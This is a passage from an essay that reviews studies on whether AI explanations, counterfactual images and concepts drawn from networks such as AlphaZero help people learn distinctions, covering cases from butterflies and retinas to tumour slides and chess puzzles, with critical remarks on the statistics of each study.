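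Letting EXPLAIN choose the images as well raised accuracy on the eye scans to 72%. With the Chinese characters, it lowered accuracy to 46%, worse than random images with maps. The algorithm measured how similar images were by the network's activations, and early in the lesson it showed two versions of the same character that looked very different to people. Most learners got the second one wrong and may not have recovered. Mac Aodha and colleagues then asked 51 workers to group the characters by appearance, and based the algorithm's measure of similarity on those groupings. They also scored by hand how easy each map was to interpret. Accuracy rose to 65%, the best result for the characters, but it isn't clear which change was responsible.

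A saliency map for one category doesn't show how it differs from another, so Goyal, Wu and colleagues compared pairs of birds in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019). Their network divides each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and computes a set of activations for each cell. The program replaces a cell from a photograph of one species with a cell from a photograph of a second species and records how much the second species' score rises. It tries all 2,401 combinations, keeps the one that raises the score most, and repeats the search until the network changes its answer. For similar species, this took 5.3 replacements on average. The first replacement often pairs the parts that matter most, such as the two beaks, and the learner sees both parts outlined.

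Goyal and colleagues tested explanations as a teaching aid on 26 graduate students in machine learning. In each session, students learned to tell two species apart from nine photographs and then classified five new ones from memory. When they made a mistake in training, some were told only that they were wrong, which revealed the right answer because there were only two options. Others also saw a saliency map or a counterfactual explanation (the outlined pair of parts). Test accuracy was 71% with no explanation, 74% with saliency maps and 79% with counterfactuals. The gain from counterfactuals over no explanation was not statistically significant by the usual standard (87% confidence rather than 95%), and their lead over saliency maps was even less certain. In a smaller study of nine people who knew nothing about machine learning, accuracy was 62% without explanations and 72% with them.

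Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, objected that Goyal and colleagues' students could see the whole bird and might have learned from parts outside the outlines. They darkened everything except the highlighted regions. They also found these regions in a different way, by multiplying three maps:

highlight = (support for species A) × (lack of support for species B) × (network's confidence)

Suppose a cardinal's red breast scores 0.9 for cardinal and 0.8 for summer tanager, another red bird, and the network's confidence there is 0.5. The program multiplies the cardinal score, one minus the tanager score, and the confidence, so the breast gets 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09. If the black face scores 0.6 for cardinal and 0.1 for tanager, with a confidence of 0.9, it gets 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.49, so the program highlights the face. An ordinary saliency map for "cardinal" would have highlighted the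 breast more than the face.

After studying ten pairs of pictures of two warbler species with these highlights, people classified 95% of 20 birds correctly, compared with 77% for people who studied the same pairs fully lit and 60% for people who saw randomly chosen regions. The 18-point lead over fully lit pictures is large, but Wang and Vasconcelos don't report the number of learners or a significance test in their main text, and the experiment covered only one pair of species. The pre-test is also weak evidence that people couldn't already tell the species apart. Everyone answered "Don't know" to all 20 questions, but nobody had yet seen which name went with which bird, so even someone who could see the difference would have had to give that answer.

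### Changing the image itself

*L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) exaggerated the difference between categories instead of highlighting it. It used a network trained to resist misleading changes to its input. When a program adjusts an image's pixels to raise such a network's score for the correct category, it tends to change features that people can see. In images of one moth species, for example, it enlarged the spots on the wings.

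Novices learned to classify moths, skin lesions or colon tissue, and saw the right answer after each attempt. One group started with exaggerated versions of images that were easy for the network, then moved on to harder and less exaggerated ones. A control group trained on random, unaltered images for the same number of trials. When tested on new, unaltered images without feedback, the first group's lead over guessing was 33% to 72% larger than the control group's. (If guessing gives 25% and the control group scores 55%, a 33% larger lead means a score of 65%.) The first group also finished training in about a fifth less time. These figures combine the effects of exaggerated images and an easier start, so they don't measure how much the exaggeration contributed.

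A counterfactual image goes further and turns a member of one category into a member of the other. Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, did this with butterflies, black holes and several other kinds of image. They start with CLIP, a network that converts any picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. To turn a monarch butterfly into a viceroy, which looks very similar, they average the embeddings of many labelled photographs of each species and take the difference:

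direction = average viceroy embedding − average monarch embedding

new embedding = old embedding + ω · direction

If each embedding had only two numbers, the average monarch might be (0.2, 0.6) and the average viceroy (0.5, 0.5). The direction from the average monarch to the average viceroy would then be (0.3, −0.1). A monarch at (0.1, 0.7) would move to (0.4, 0.6) if ω is 1, or to (0.7, 0.5) if ω is 2. Chiquier and colleagues set ω to 2 for most kinds of image. A negative ω makes the butterfly more monarch-like.

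The next step is to turn the new embedding back into a picture of the same butterfly. A diffusion model produces pictures by starting from noise and cleaning it up in many small steps, guided by an embedding. At each step it calculates:

next picture = μ(current picture, embedding) + σ · z

Here μ is the model's slightly cleaner version of the picture, z is random noise, and σ sets how much noise to add. If z were random, the result would be some viceroy or other, in a different pose. Chiquier and colleagues instead work backwards from the original photograph to find the values of z that would reproduce it exactly with its old embedding:

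z = (next picture − μ(current picture, old embedding)) / σ

They then run the model again with the same z values and the new embedding. The z values preserve the pose and most of the background, while the embedding changes the species. Skipping some of the early steps keeps the result even closer to the original. The learner watches a video of the real photograph turning into the altered one, so anything that moves or changes colour may be a difference between the species.

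The direction is a simple concept vector, but it comes from labelled photographs and CLIP, a general-purpose network, not from a classifier that has learned to tell the species apart. The images therefore show how two labelled collections differ, not why any particular model makes its decisions. To use the method on a category that only a model can recognise, a researcher could label the photographs with that model's answers. This would work only if CLIP's representations also capture the difference, and the images would reflect any mistakes in the model's answers.

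### Three minutes with butterflies and black holes

Chiquier and colleagues tested their images on student volunteers in two tasks. One was to tell monarch butterflies from viceroys, and the other was to tell apart two kinds of simulated black hole, which differ in how magnetic fields affect the gas falling in. The volunteers had no prior knowledge of either subject. For each task, ten people studied labelled images for three minutes. Another ten studied the labelled images for one minute and DIFFusion's videos for two, and a third group of ten did the same with videos from the best competing method. Everyone then labelled 50 images, half from each category.

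People who studied only labelled images scored 78.6% on black holes and 61.6% on butterflies. With DIFFusion's videos, people scored 90.8% and 87.8%. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.016 and p = 0.004). For someone without bias, these scores correspond to a rise in d′ from about 1.6 to 2.7 on black holes and from about 0.6 to 2.3 on butterflies. The comparison is fair because everyone studied for the same time and the control group had labels.

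The size of the benefit is much less certain. The averages and standard deviations that Chiquier and colleagues report give a 95% confidence interval for the gain of about 2 to 22 percentage points on black holes and 9 to 43 on butterflies. In a group of ten, one person who learned the difference perfectly but mixed up the two names would lower the average by ten points. Chiquier and colleagues didn't use a pre-test to check whether the groups started out equal, and they don't say whether they assigned people at random. They tested people right after the three minutes, so we don't know whether the learning lasted until the next day.

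People who watched the competing method's videos scored 77.2% on black holes and 62.8% on butterflies, almost the same as with labelled images alone. This is surprising, because the researchers showed only videos in which the altered image had fooled a set of image classifiers. With butterflies, the method fooled the classifiers every time, but in the examples that Chiquier and colleagues present, it failed to add the dark line that crosses a viceroy's wings. Evidently, an image can change enough to switch a classifier's answer without showing a person the feature they need. Researchers therefore have to test counterfactual images on people to find out whether they can teach.

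The experiment also lacked a group that received a written description. According to the project page for *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, viceroys have a line across their wings and monarchs don't. People who read that sentence might do as well as those who watched the videos, just as novices learned to sex chicks from a single sheet of instructions. For the black holes, the page lists more uniform wisps in one kind and a more prominent ring of light in the other. These differences of degree are harder to apply from a description, so the videos may have a greater advantage over text there. However, the videos helped more with the butterflies, perhaps because people were already good at telling the black holes apart from labels alone.

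### How much longer practice could do

In most of these experiments, people who learned from labels alone had very little practice. In *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, Hegdé (2020) gave participants much more. Hegdé uses "deep learning" to mean that people learned from many labelled images, as neural networks do, but the study didn't use a network. Fourteen people without medical training looked at mammograms for as long as they liked and decided whether each showed cancer. They heard a sound when they were right.

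They practised until their d′ stayed at 1.35 or above, about 75% correct, for three consecutive blocks of 48 images. This took 24.7 blocks on average, or nearly 1,200 images. The fastest learner needed 576, close to the 600 that Raat and colleagues give for the study. All 14 improved significantly on separate test images without feedback. They also came to look at the cancerous region just before answering, although nobody had shown them where it was. So people can eventually learn from labels where to look as well as what to answer, at least for the specks and lumps in these mammograms, which are among the easiest signs of breast cancer to see. Three more people dropped out before reaching the required level, and might never have done so.

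Guidance seemed to speed this up. Eleven other people, who saw a radiologist's outline of the suspicious region after each answer, needed only 14.9 blocks on average. But Hegdé did not assign people to the two experiments at random, and the people who saw outlines also had a sharper screen. Four more people saw the diagnosis and a radiologist's notes as well. Hegdé reports that they needed 10.0 blocks on average and that they needed between 9 and 22. These figures can't both be right, because if one person needed 22 blocks and nobody needed fewer than 9, the average of the four is at least 12.25.

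The table compares accuracy on new items in the experiments that included a group taught with labels alone. For Mac Aodha and colleagues, it gives the results with randomly chosen images.

| Study | Categories (score from guessing) | Training | Labels alone | With chosen examples or explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Coloured shapes (50%) | 2 examples per concept | 71% | 76% |
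| Mac Aodha and colleagues | Butterflies (20%) | 20 images | 65% | 67% |
| Mac Aodha and colleagues | Eye scans (33%) | 20 images | 51% | 63% |
| Mac Aodha and colleagues | Chinese characters (33%) | 20 images | 47% | 59% |
| Goyal and colleagues | Birds (50%) | 9 images | 71% | 79% |
| Wang and Vasconcelos | Birds (50%) | 10 pairs | 77% | 95% |
| Chiquier and colleagues | Black holes (50%) | 3 minutes | 79% | 91% |
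| Chiquier and colleagues | Butterflies (50%) | 3 minutes | 62% | 88% |

Learners given extra help did better every time than those given labels alone, which would be unlikely if the help had no effect. But nobody in the table's studies trained for long, and the people with labels alone might have caught up after 1,200 images. Each team was also testing a method it had invented, and teams are less likely to publish a method that fails.

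One large experiment found no learning. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) had 1,200 people identify three similar species of bee. They classified ten photographs alone, ten with a network's prediction on the screen, and ten more alone. Four of the six groups also saw explanations with the predictions, based either on concepts or on similar photographs. None of the groups did better on the last ten than on the first ten. Unlike the training in the table, this training never showed people the correct answer. They saw only the network's prediction, which was sometimes wrong, and they could complete the task by copying it. Ten photographs may also have been too few to learn from.

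### When the images teach the wrong difference

DIFFusion's direction contains every average difference between two collections of photographs, including differences that aren't part of the categories themselves. Chiquier and colleagues give the example of two grasses, squirreltail, which grows in dry places, and Canada wild rye, which grows in humid ones. When they turned images of squirreltail into images of wild rye, the background changed more than the plant did. A learner who studied these images could end up telling the grasses apart by their surroundings. If 90% of the photographs of each grass showed its usual surroundings, this learner would score 90% on a test drawn from the same collection and might seem to have learned to recognize the plants.

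The problem affects some categories more than others. Chiquier and colleagues turned images of dachshunds into images of corgis, using photographs in which breed was correlated with a jungle or desert background. The dog changed more than the background did. They suggest this is because the two breeds differ more from each other than the grasses do, and stand out more from their surroundings.

Chiquier and colleagues also see a use for this flaw, since the images can reveal an unnoticed bias in a dataset. But people can spot the mistake with the grasses only because they already know which part of the picture is the plant. A novice watching an X-ray or a simulated black hole change has no such knowledge, and can't tell a real difference from an accident of data collection. A test on images in which the suspected accident points to the wrong answer would expose the mistake.

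## Can people learn a distinction that no human expert could make?

Butterfly experts already know how to tell a monarch from a viceroy. Delavari and colleagues tried to teach people to tell photographs of men's retinas from photographs of women's, a distinction that no expert could have explained. The skill has little clinical use, because a patient's record already gives their sex. But the records also supply a correct label for every photograph, so the researchers could check both the network's answers and the people's.

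The researchers used the network's explanations to come up with possible differences between the sexes, measured those differences in new photographs, and taught people the ones that held up.

### From explanations to hypotheses

The team trained a network on about 3,300 photographs, using only healthy eyes so that the network couldn't rely on illnesses that are more common in one sex. On photographs of new patients, its AUC was 0.66 for a public collection and 0.73 for images from Vancouver General Hospital. A second network, trained on the same photographs with shuffled labels, did no better than chance.

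The researchers then looked at two kinds of explanation. Saliency maps highlighted the blood vessels, the optic disc (the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and, to some extent, the fovea, which provides sharp central vision. The maps couldn't show how the vessels differed, so the researchers had a program alter photographs until the network scored them as more male or more female. The more male versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges. In the more female versions, the disc faded.

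These pictures suggested that men have more prominent vessels and optic discs. The researchers broke this down into 14 hypotheses that a program could check by measurement. For example, it traced the vessels and counted their branch points, and it averaged the brightness of a narrow ring around the disc.

Testing 14 hypotheses at the usual 5% level would produce 0.7 false positives on average, even if men's and women's eyes were identical. Delavari and colleagues therefore tested all 14 on 100 photographs that the network had never seen. They retested the nine that passed on another 400 photographs, correcting for the number of tests, and five passed. The table gives effect sizes for the differences between men's and women's eyes.

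| Prediction for men's eyes | First test (100 photographs) | Second test (400 photographs) | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| More branching points | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| More vessel coverage, upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
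| More vessel coverage, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
| Smaller vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |

The table leaves out vessel coverage in the lower outer quarter, which also failed the second test. Judging by the published p-values, a tenth hypothesis, that men have more vessel coverage around the fovea, passed the first test, but the researchers didn't retest it.

The pictures and the first test both suggested that men have larger optic discs, but the second test kept this from being taught as a useful cue. With a difference of 0.12, someone who used the cue perfectly would get only about 53% of pairs right.

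All the effects shrank in the second test. Some shrinkage is normal, because chance often inflates the effects that pass a first test. But the effect for the number of branches shrank by more than chance would usually explain, so the two sets of photographs may have differed in some other way. Both sets came from one hospital, and the differences might be smaller elsewhere. The published p-values correspond to one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests, three of the five features would have passed.

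### Fifteen minutes of training

Delavari and colleagues then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Participants first picked the man's eye in each of 100 pairs of photographs, with no time limit and no feedback. They then watched a short presentation that described and illustrated the differences, and practised on 50 pairs with the right answer highlighted after each choice. This lesson took about 15 minutes. Afterwards they judged 100 pairs without feedback.

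| Group | Before | During practice | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Novices | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

In both groups, sensitivity (d′) rose from less than 0.1 to nearly 0.6. At that level, an unbiased person judging one photograph at a time would be right about 61% of the time. The gain was highly statistically significant, and the ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage.

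People within each group seem to have learned about equally well. If everyone had the same true accuracy of around 66%, chance alone would give their scores on 100 pairs a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. The groups' actual standard deviations were 4.0 and 3.7. This may be why participants' general ability to recognise objects, which the researchers also tested, didn't predict how much they improved.

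Before training, by contrast, scores varied more than guessing would produce, with standard deviations of 6.5 points for the ophthalmologists and 8.0 for the novices, compared with 5 for guessers. Perhaps some people were already judging by a visible feature, such as the vessels, but some of them linked it to the wrong sex, which could keep the average near 50%. If so, these people could already see part of the difference and mainly needed to learn which sex it went with.

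People also did better in practice than on the test that followed, which is odd. The practice pairs may have been the 100 photographs from the first round, where the differences were larger, and that would explain the better scores. The paper's main text doesn't specify which photographs people saw, but the totals are consistent with this. Two tests of 100 pairs and 50 practice pairs require 500 photographs if none is repeated, and the researchers had set aside exactly 500 for testing their hypotheses.

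The comparison with the network also depends on which photographs people saw. Delavari and colleagues note that people did about as well as the network, which they consider consistent with people having adopted everything the researchers had drawn from it. People's score of 66% on pairs matches the network's AUC of 0.66 on the public collection. But if the photographs came from the Vancouver hospital, the fairer comparison is with the network's AUC of 0.73 there, and people did somewhat worse than that.

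Equal scores wouldn't show that people had learned what the network knew, either. The second round of measurements gives a rough limit on how far the five features could take anyone. If the features were independent and a person weighed them perfectly, their effect sizes would combine like this:

d′ = √(0.27² + 0.30² + 0.21² + 0.19² + 0.24²) ≈ 0.55

That is equivalent to 65% on pairs. But four of the five features describe the same blood vessels, so they largely repeat each other. With only the branching points and the dark ring, d′ would be about 0.38, or 61% on pairs. If the test photographs were typical of the second round, people who scored 66% did at least as well as the taught features should allow. They may have judged the vessels more accurately than the measuring program did, or picked up other differences from the 50 labelled pairs.

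The experiment can't show whether people learned from the presentation or from the 50 labelled pairs, because no group practised on the same pairs without the presentation. Fifty pairs isn't many, and Raat and colleagues' trainees gained little from thousands of labelled mammograms, so the presentation probably helped. But people learn some distinctions from labels much faster than others, and nobody has measured how fast they learn this one. The researchers tested people straight after the lesson, so it is unknown whether the skill lasted.

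### Heat maps on X-rays

*From AI to Eye*, by Faghani, Tiegs-Heiden and colleagues, did include a labelled-examples control. Their network could tell men's knees from women's on X-rays with 96% accuracy. Six readers first tried the task and averaged 62%. All six then studied X-rays labelled with the patient's sex, and three of them also saw heat maps made by occlusion. After two weeks, all six took a test on 50 new X-rays.

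The six readers now averaged 77%. Those who had seen heat maps scored 80% and those who had seen only labels scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). Only the heat-map group had improved significantly on its first score, but this is not evidence that the maps helped. With three people in each group, one group's gain can easily be significant and the other's not, even if the true gains are equal.

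At this level of accuracy, one reader's score on 50 X-rays varies by luck with a standard deviation of about six points, as large as the difference between the groups. Even if luck were the only source of variation, the experiment would have needed about 16 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real six-point difference. The published abstract also doesn't include each group's starting score. So the maps may have helped, but the readers who had only labels also did well.

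The knee readers started above chance, so they could already make the distinction to some extent. In *Beyond Human Perception*, Yune, Lee and colleagues (2018) tried something similar with hand X-rays, which their two radiologists couldn't sort by sex at all. The patients were aged 5 to 70, with a median age of 12, so size was a poor guide. The network was right 96% of the time, while the radiologists scored 58% and 46% on 50 X-rays.

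One radiologist then studied 70 labelled X-rays and the other studied 120. Each X-ray came with a heat map and similar examples from the network's training set. The radiologists discussed what they had seen but found no consistent pattern. When they sorted the original 50 X-rays again, they scored 58% and 42%. The second radiologist gave the same answer as before on 76% of the X-rays, which suggests that the radiologist was fairly consistently using some cue that had little to do with sex.

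A test with two people and 50 X-rays can't rule out a modest improvement. Yune and colleagues left the radiologists to work out what the highlighted areas had in common, whereas in the retinal study, Delavari and colleagues worked this out beforehand and gave people a tested description. Delavari and colleagues compare their result to chick sexing, where finding the feature may have been harder than learning to use it. The lack of a description may explain the different results, but the radiologists reading the hand X-rays also had no practice with feedback.

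### Are these the network's cues?

Delavari and colleagues' measurements show that men's and women's retinas differ in five ways, but not that the network uses those differences. A researcher could test this by darkening the ring around the disc in photographs, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the network's score became more male.

The altered photographs contained thick vessels, but none of the five features that passed both tests measures thickness directly. Three concern how much the vessels branch and how long they are, and a fourth, the area they cover, depends only partly on thickness. The researchers may have seen one difference in the photographs and then found another that accompanies it. This doesn't undermine their method, because they treat the explanations only as inspiration for hypotheses, but it means that a person could learn to tell the sexes apart without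 learning how the network does it.

Better networks probably use other cues too. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained on about 174,000 photographs that reached an AUC of 0.93. It classified patients from another hospital correctly 85% of the time when the fovea was healthy and 69% of the time when disease affected it. This suggests that the network relies on the fovea, although diseased eyes may also be harder to classify for other reasons. None of the five features that Delavari and colleagues verified involves the fovea.

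Korot and colleagues also gave their network 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to assess, and it still got 77% right. They suggest the network responds to slight variations in brightness that people probably can't distinguish. If so, no description could teach people that part of the network's skill.

Ipek Oruc, who supervised the retinal study, is more optimistic. According to the Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health, she thinks the gap between 66% and 100% means that researchers have more differences to discover. They probably will find some, but the gap may also have other causes, such as overlap between the sexes or differences that people can't see.

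People can also find differences without looking inside a network. Delavari and colleagues describe a study by Yamashita and others, who knew that a network could identify sex from the retina and so measured about 40 retinal features chosen from clinical knowledge. Several differed between men and women, and together they were enough to classify 78% of eyes correctly. Some of the differences may be false positives, because the researchers tested all the features on one set of photographs without correcting for the number of tests. The network helped mainly by showing that there was a difference to find. Faghani and colleagues think that knowing a difference existed also motivated the readers in their own study. To test explanations fairly, researchers should therefore tell the control group that a network can make the distinction.

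### Fat next to a tumour

Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), at Google and the Medical University of Graz, used a different method to find a feature that predicts how long patients with bowel cancer survive. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, they trained a network on microscope slides of tumours and the patients' outcomes, without specifying which features mattered. The network predicted five-year survival with an AUC of about 0.70.

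To find out what its risk scores depended on, they cut the slides into small patches. A separate network, trained to judge how similar everyday photographs are, turned 100,000 patches into embeddings, and a program sorted these into 200 clusters of similar-looking patches. The researchers then worked out what share of each patient's tumour belonged to each cluster and fitted an equation:

risk score ≈ b₀ + b₁ · share₁ + b₂ · share₂ + … + b₂₀₀ · share₂₀₀

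This equation accounted for 73% of the variation in risk scores in one group of patients and 80% in another. Standard information, such as the patient's age and how far the cancer had spread, accounted for 18%. Patches in the highest-risk cluster had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 in the next highest. They showed small groups of abnormal tumour cells next to fat, and the researchers named this the tumour adipose feature.

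The amount of this feature, as measured by the program, predicted survival almost as well as the whole network did, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68 in the two groups. However, the clusters came from a different network, so they show what tends to accompany a high risk score but not how the survival network calculates it.

Five of the researchers, two of them pathologists, then learned to recognise the feature. They studied 50 examples, practised on 50 more patches with feedback, and judged 200 new ones. The two pathologists agreed with the clustering program on 87% and 90.5% of the new patches, and the other three agreed with it on 90% to 95.5%. They had helped to discover the feature and took no pre-test. The test measured whether they could reproduce the program's clusters, not whether they could predict survival.

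In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, L’Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues compared pathologists' judgements with patients' outcomes. Two Italian pathologists studied the examples, discussed them, and practised on old cases from their own hospital. They then examined slides from 258 other patients under an ordinary microscope, without knowing the outcomes, and recorded whether the feature was absent, present in one place, in several places or widespread.

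The medical experts agreed on whether the feature was widespread in 90% of patients. Patients in whom it was widespread died at 1.87 times the rate of patients without it, after adjustment for cancer stage (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.85). There was no clear increase when the feature appeared in only one or a few places. So people can learn this feature from a model's examples and then use it, without the model, to sort patients by risk. Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) describes this as the first known demonstration that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning.

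The pathologists may not have learned to see anything new, though. They could presumably recognise both fat and tumour cells already, and they learned from the model that the combination mattered. L'Imperio and colleagues didn't test how well the pathologists could judge a patient's risk before the training, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

Other pathologists had also noticed the combination independently. A German group described direct contact between tumour and fat cells in 2021, the same year as Wulczyn and colleagues, and later research found that the two groups' features overlap. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) pooled data from seven groups of patients (5,932 people) whose slides had been checked for this contact. Patients who had it died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of the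 others (1.55 to 2.01). All the studies were retrospective, and Reitsam had led several of them.

This is good evidence that the model had found something real, but it also makes the tumour adipose feature a weak example of a distinction beyond human experts. The human version has a simple definition: in at least one place, a tumour gland or a group of five tumour cells must touch fat cells, with no other tissue or inflammation in between. Pathologists who use this rule seem to agree somewhat more than the two Italians did, although they were judging different slides.

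*Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026), which covers more than 4,000 patients, suggests that other models respond to the same thing. Tumours in contact with fat were more common among those that models had scored as high risk. This is again a correlation, and these tumours also tended to have other known signs of danger.

### Newer work on the retina

Two recent studies of retinal photographs show that much of this research is still at an early stage. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) applied the first half of their method to eyes damaged by diabetes. They matched men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease, and trained two networks that reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The saliency maps highlighted the area around the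 fovea in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men.

From this they suggest that women with diabetes may be more prone to swelling near the fovea, and men to the growth of abnormal blood vessels. This would be more useful to a doctor than knowing a patient's sex, but it is still a hypothesis. Nine of the 14 hypotheses from the healthy eyes didn't pass both rounds of testing, so there is good reason to wait before teaching this one. Oruc's team is working on a follow-up study, according to the Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention*.

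Experts can also sometimes see more than researchers assume. In *Detection of Myopia from Colour Fundus Photographs Using YOLO-Based Computer-Vision Models* (2026), five ophthalmologists judged 50 photographs of the retina for short-sightedness. Their combined answers had an AUC of 0.83, close to the best network's 0.86, although the paper describes short-sightedness without eye disease as very hard for people to identify from such photographs. The ophthalmologists had no training for the task, so a study that taught them without a pre-test could have credited the lesson with skill they already had. The short-sighted patients were also much younger, averaging 27 years old compared with 40 for the others, so both the doctors and the network may have been responding partly to signs of age.

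## Can top players learn new ideas from a superhuman game system?

Chess grandmasters may be in a similar position to the pathologists who learned the tumour adipose feature. They already know most of the plans that the chess program AlphaZero uses, but may lack a sense of when a familiar idea applies. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such ideas inside AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, preprint 2023, journal version 2025).

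### Finding a concept in AlphaZero's search

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program. The network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win, and the search program uses these estimates to explore thousands of possible continuations. For any position, the researchers can therefore see the line of play that AlphaZero chose and others that it explored but rejected.

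They fed the positions along both lines into the network and recorded the activations, z, in one layer. They then looked for a concept vector, v, that scores the preferred line at least as high as the rejected one at every step:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ are the activations at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ are those at the same step of the rejected line. Minimising the sum pushes most entries of v to zero, so the concept depends on only a few activations. A vector of all zeros would satisfy the formula as written, so a working version must also require a minimum gap between the two scores.

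Suppose the layer has three activations and the required gap is 1. The preferred line's activations minus the rejected line's are (1, 0, −1) at the first step and (1, 0.5, 1) at the second. The vector (1, 0, 0) gives the preferred line a lead of 1 at both steps. The vector (0, 0, −1) is just as small and gives the same lead at the first step, but it puts the rejected line ahead at the second.

Schut and colleagues also compared AlphaZero's chosen line with rejected lines that branch off later, leaving out any that AlphaZero rated about as highly as its choice. They reversed the inequality to find things AlphaZero avoided, such as losing a piece.

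The main layer the researchers studied has 16,384 activations, and each vector has to satisfy only a few dozen comparisons. Many different vectors could satisfy them, and the sparsest isn't necessarily the one that explains AlphaZero's choice. The researchers therefore tested the method on strategic themes that chess teachers already use. The vectors for these themes satisfied 92% of the comparisons on new examples, and adding a theme's vector to the network's activations helped it solve more puzzles on that theme. This is good evidence that the method can find real concepts, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero relies on any particular new concept.

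### Filtering the candidates

To favour advanced ideas, the researchers used only positions where the finished AlphaZero disagreed with an earlier version of itself that was 75 Elo points weaker. (Elo is the rating system for chess players. By the usual formula, a lead of 75 points means scoring about 61% against the weaker side.)

They then tested whether each concept could be taught to another network, using prototypes of the concept, which are positions where its vector scores AlphaZero's preferred line above a rejected one at every step. The student was a still earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of these prototypes. The researchers trained it to imitate AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

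In the examples Schut and colleagues present, students learned much more from a concept's prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. AlphaZero had needed between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play to reach the same level. However, students trained on prototypes also did better on random test positions, so the prototypes may have been better training material in general, as well as for the specific concept.

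The second filter was for novelty. The researchers took 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's, and found the main directions in which the network's activations varied within each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the first k directions:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried. This filter removed a further 27.1%. About 17 out of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

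This measures what appears in games, not what players know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but seldom get to use it. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, so they would probably fit those games slightly better even if they contained nothing new.

### One of the puzzles

In one position, White is about to make the ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero instead moves it to g5, then retreats it to e3 if Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6. This seems to achieve nothing except making Black move a pawn.

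The pawn becomes important a few moves later. In one continuation, White lets Black take the queen in return for a knight and a bishop. Players usually count a queen as nine points and a knight and bishop together as six, so they learn to avoid this trade. But with the pawn on h6, Black's king is exposed and White has the better position, though White would be losing if the pawn were still on its original square. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" because it provokes the pawn's advance.

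In a second puzzle on the same concept, White prepares to push a pawn that shelters its own king. Schut and colleagues acknowledge in the journal version that it is hard to see what the two puzzles have in common. They describe the concept roughly as improving one's own pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, which would fit much of good chess. They also drew a graph of how the new concepts relate to familiar ones, such as control of space, but it contains 29% of all possible links, so any one link is of little help in understanding what a concept means.

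The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before training and two of four new ones afterwards. The solution to one of those two was to attack a pawn with a bishop, forcing Black's rook to retreat and defend it, and then to start play on the other side of the board.

### Four grandmasters

The preprint names the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but reports their individual scores anonymously. They worked at home and were asked to spend two hours on a first set of puzzles, one hour studying AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, and two hours on a new set. Each player's puzzles covered three or four concepts, different from the other players', with four puzzles per concept in each set. Nobody described the concepts or told the players which puzzles belonged together, so they had only examples to learn from. An answer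 counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave a wrong reason for it.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four (sum of the rows) | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint reported only percentages and gave the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16 puzzles. The journal version counts 15 puzzles, which makes the score 47%, but its table still lists the gain as six percentage points. The first player accounts for five of the eleven extra solutions.

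The journal version also breaks the results down by concept. Of the 13 concepts, players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles out of four. The reported standard error is 0.12, but it must be at least 0.32 given eight gains, two losses and a total gain of 11 puzzles. The 95% confidence interval is therefore at least as wide as about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles, so the improvement probably wasn't luck, but it could have been small.

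### Did they learn the concepts?

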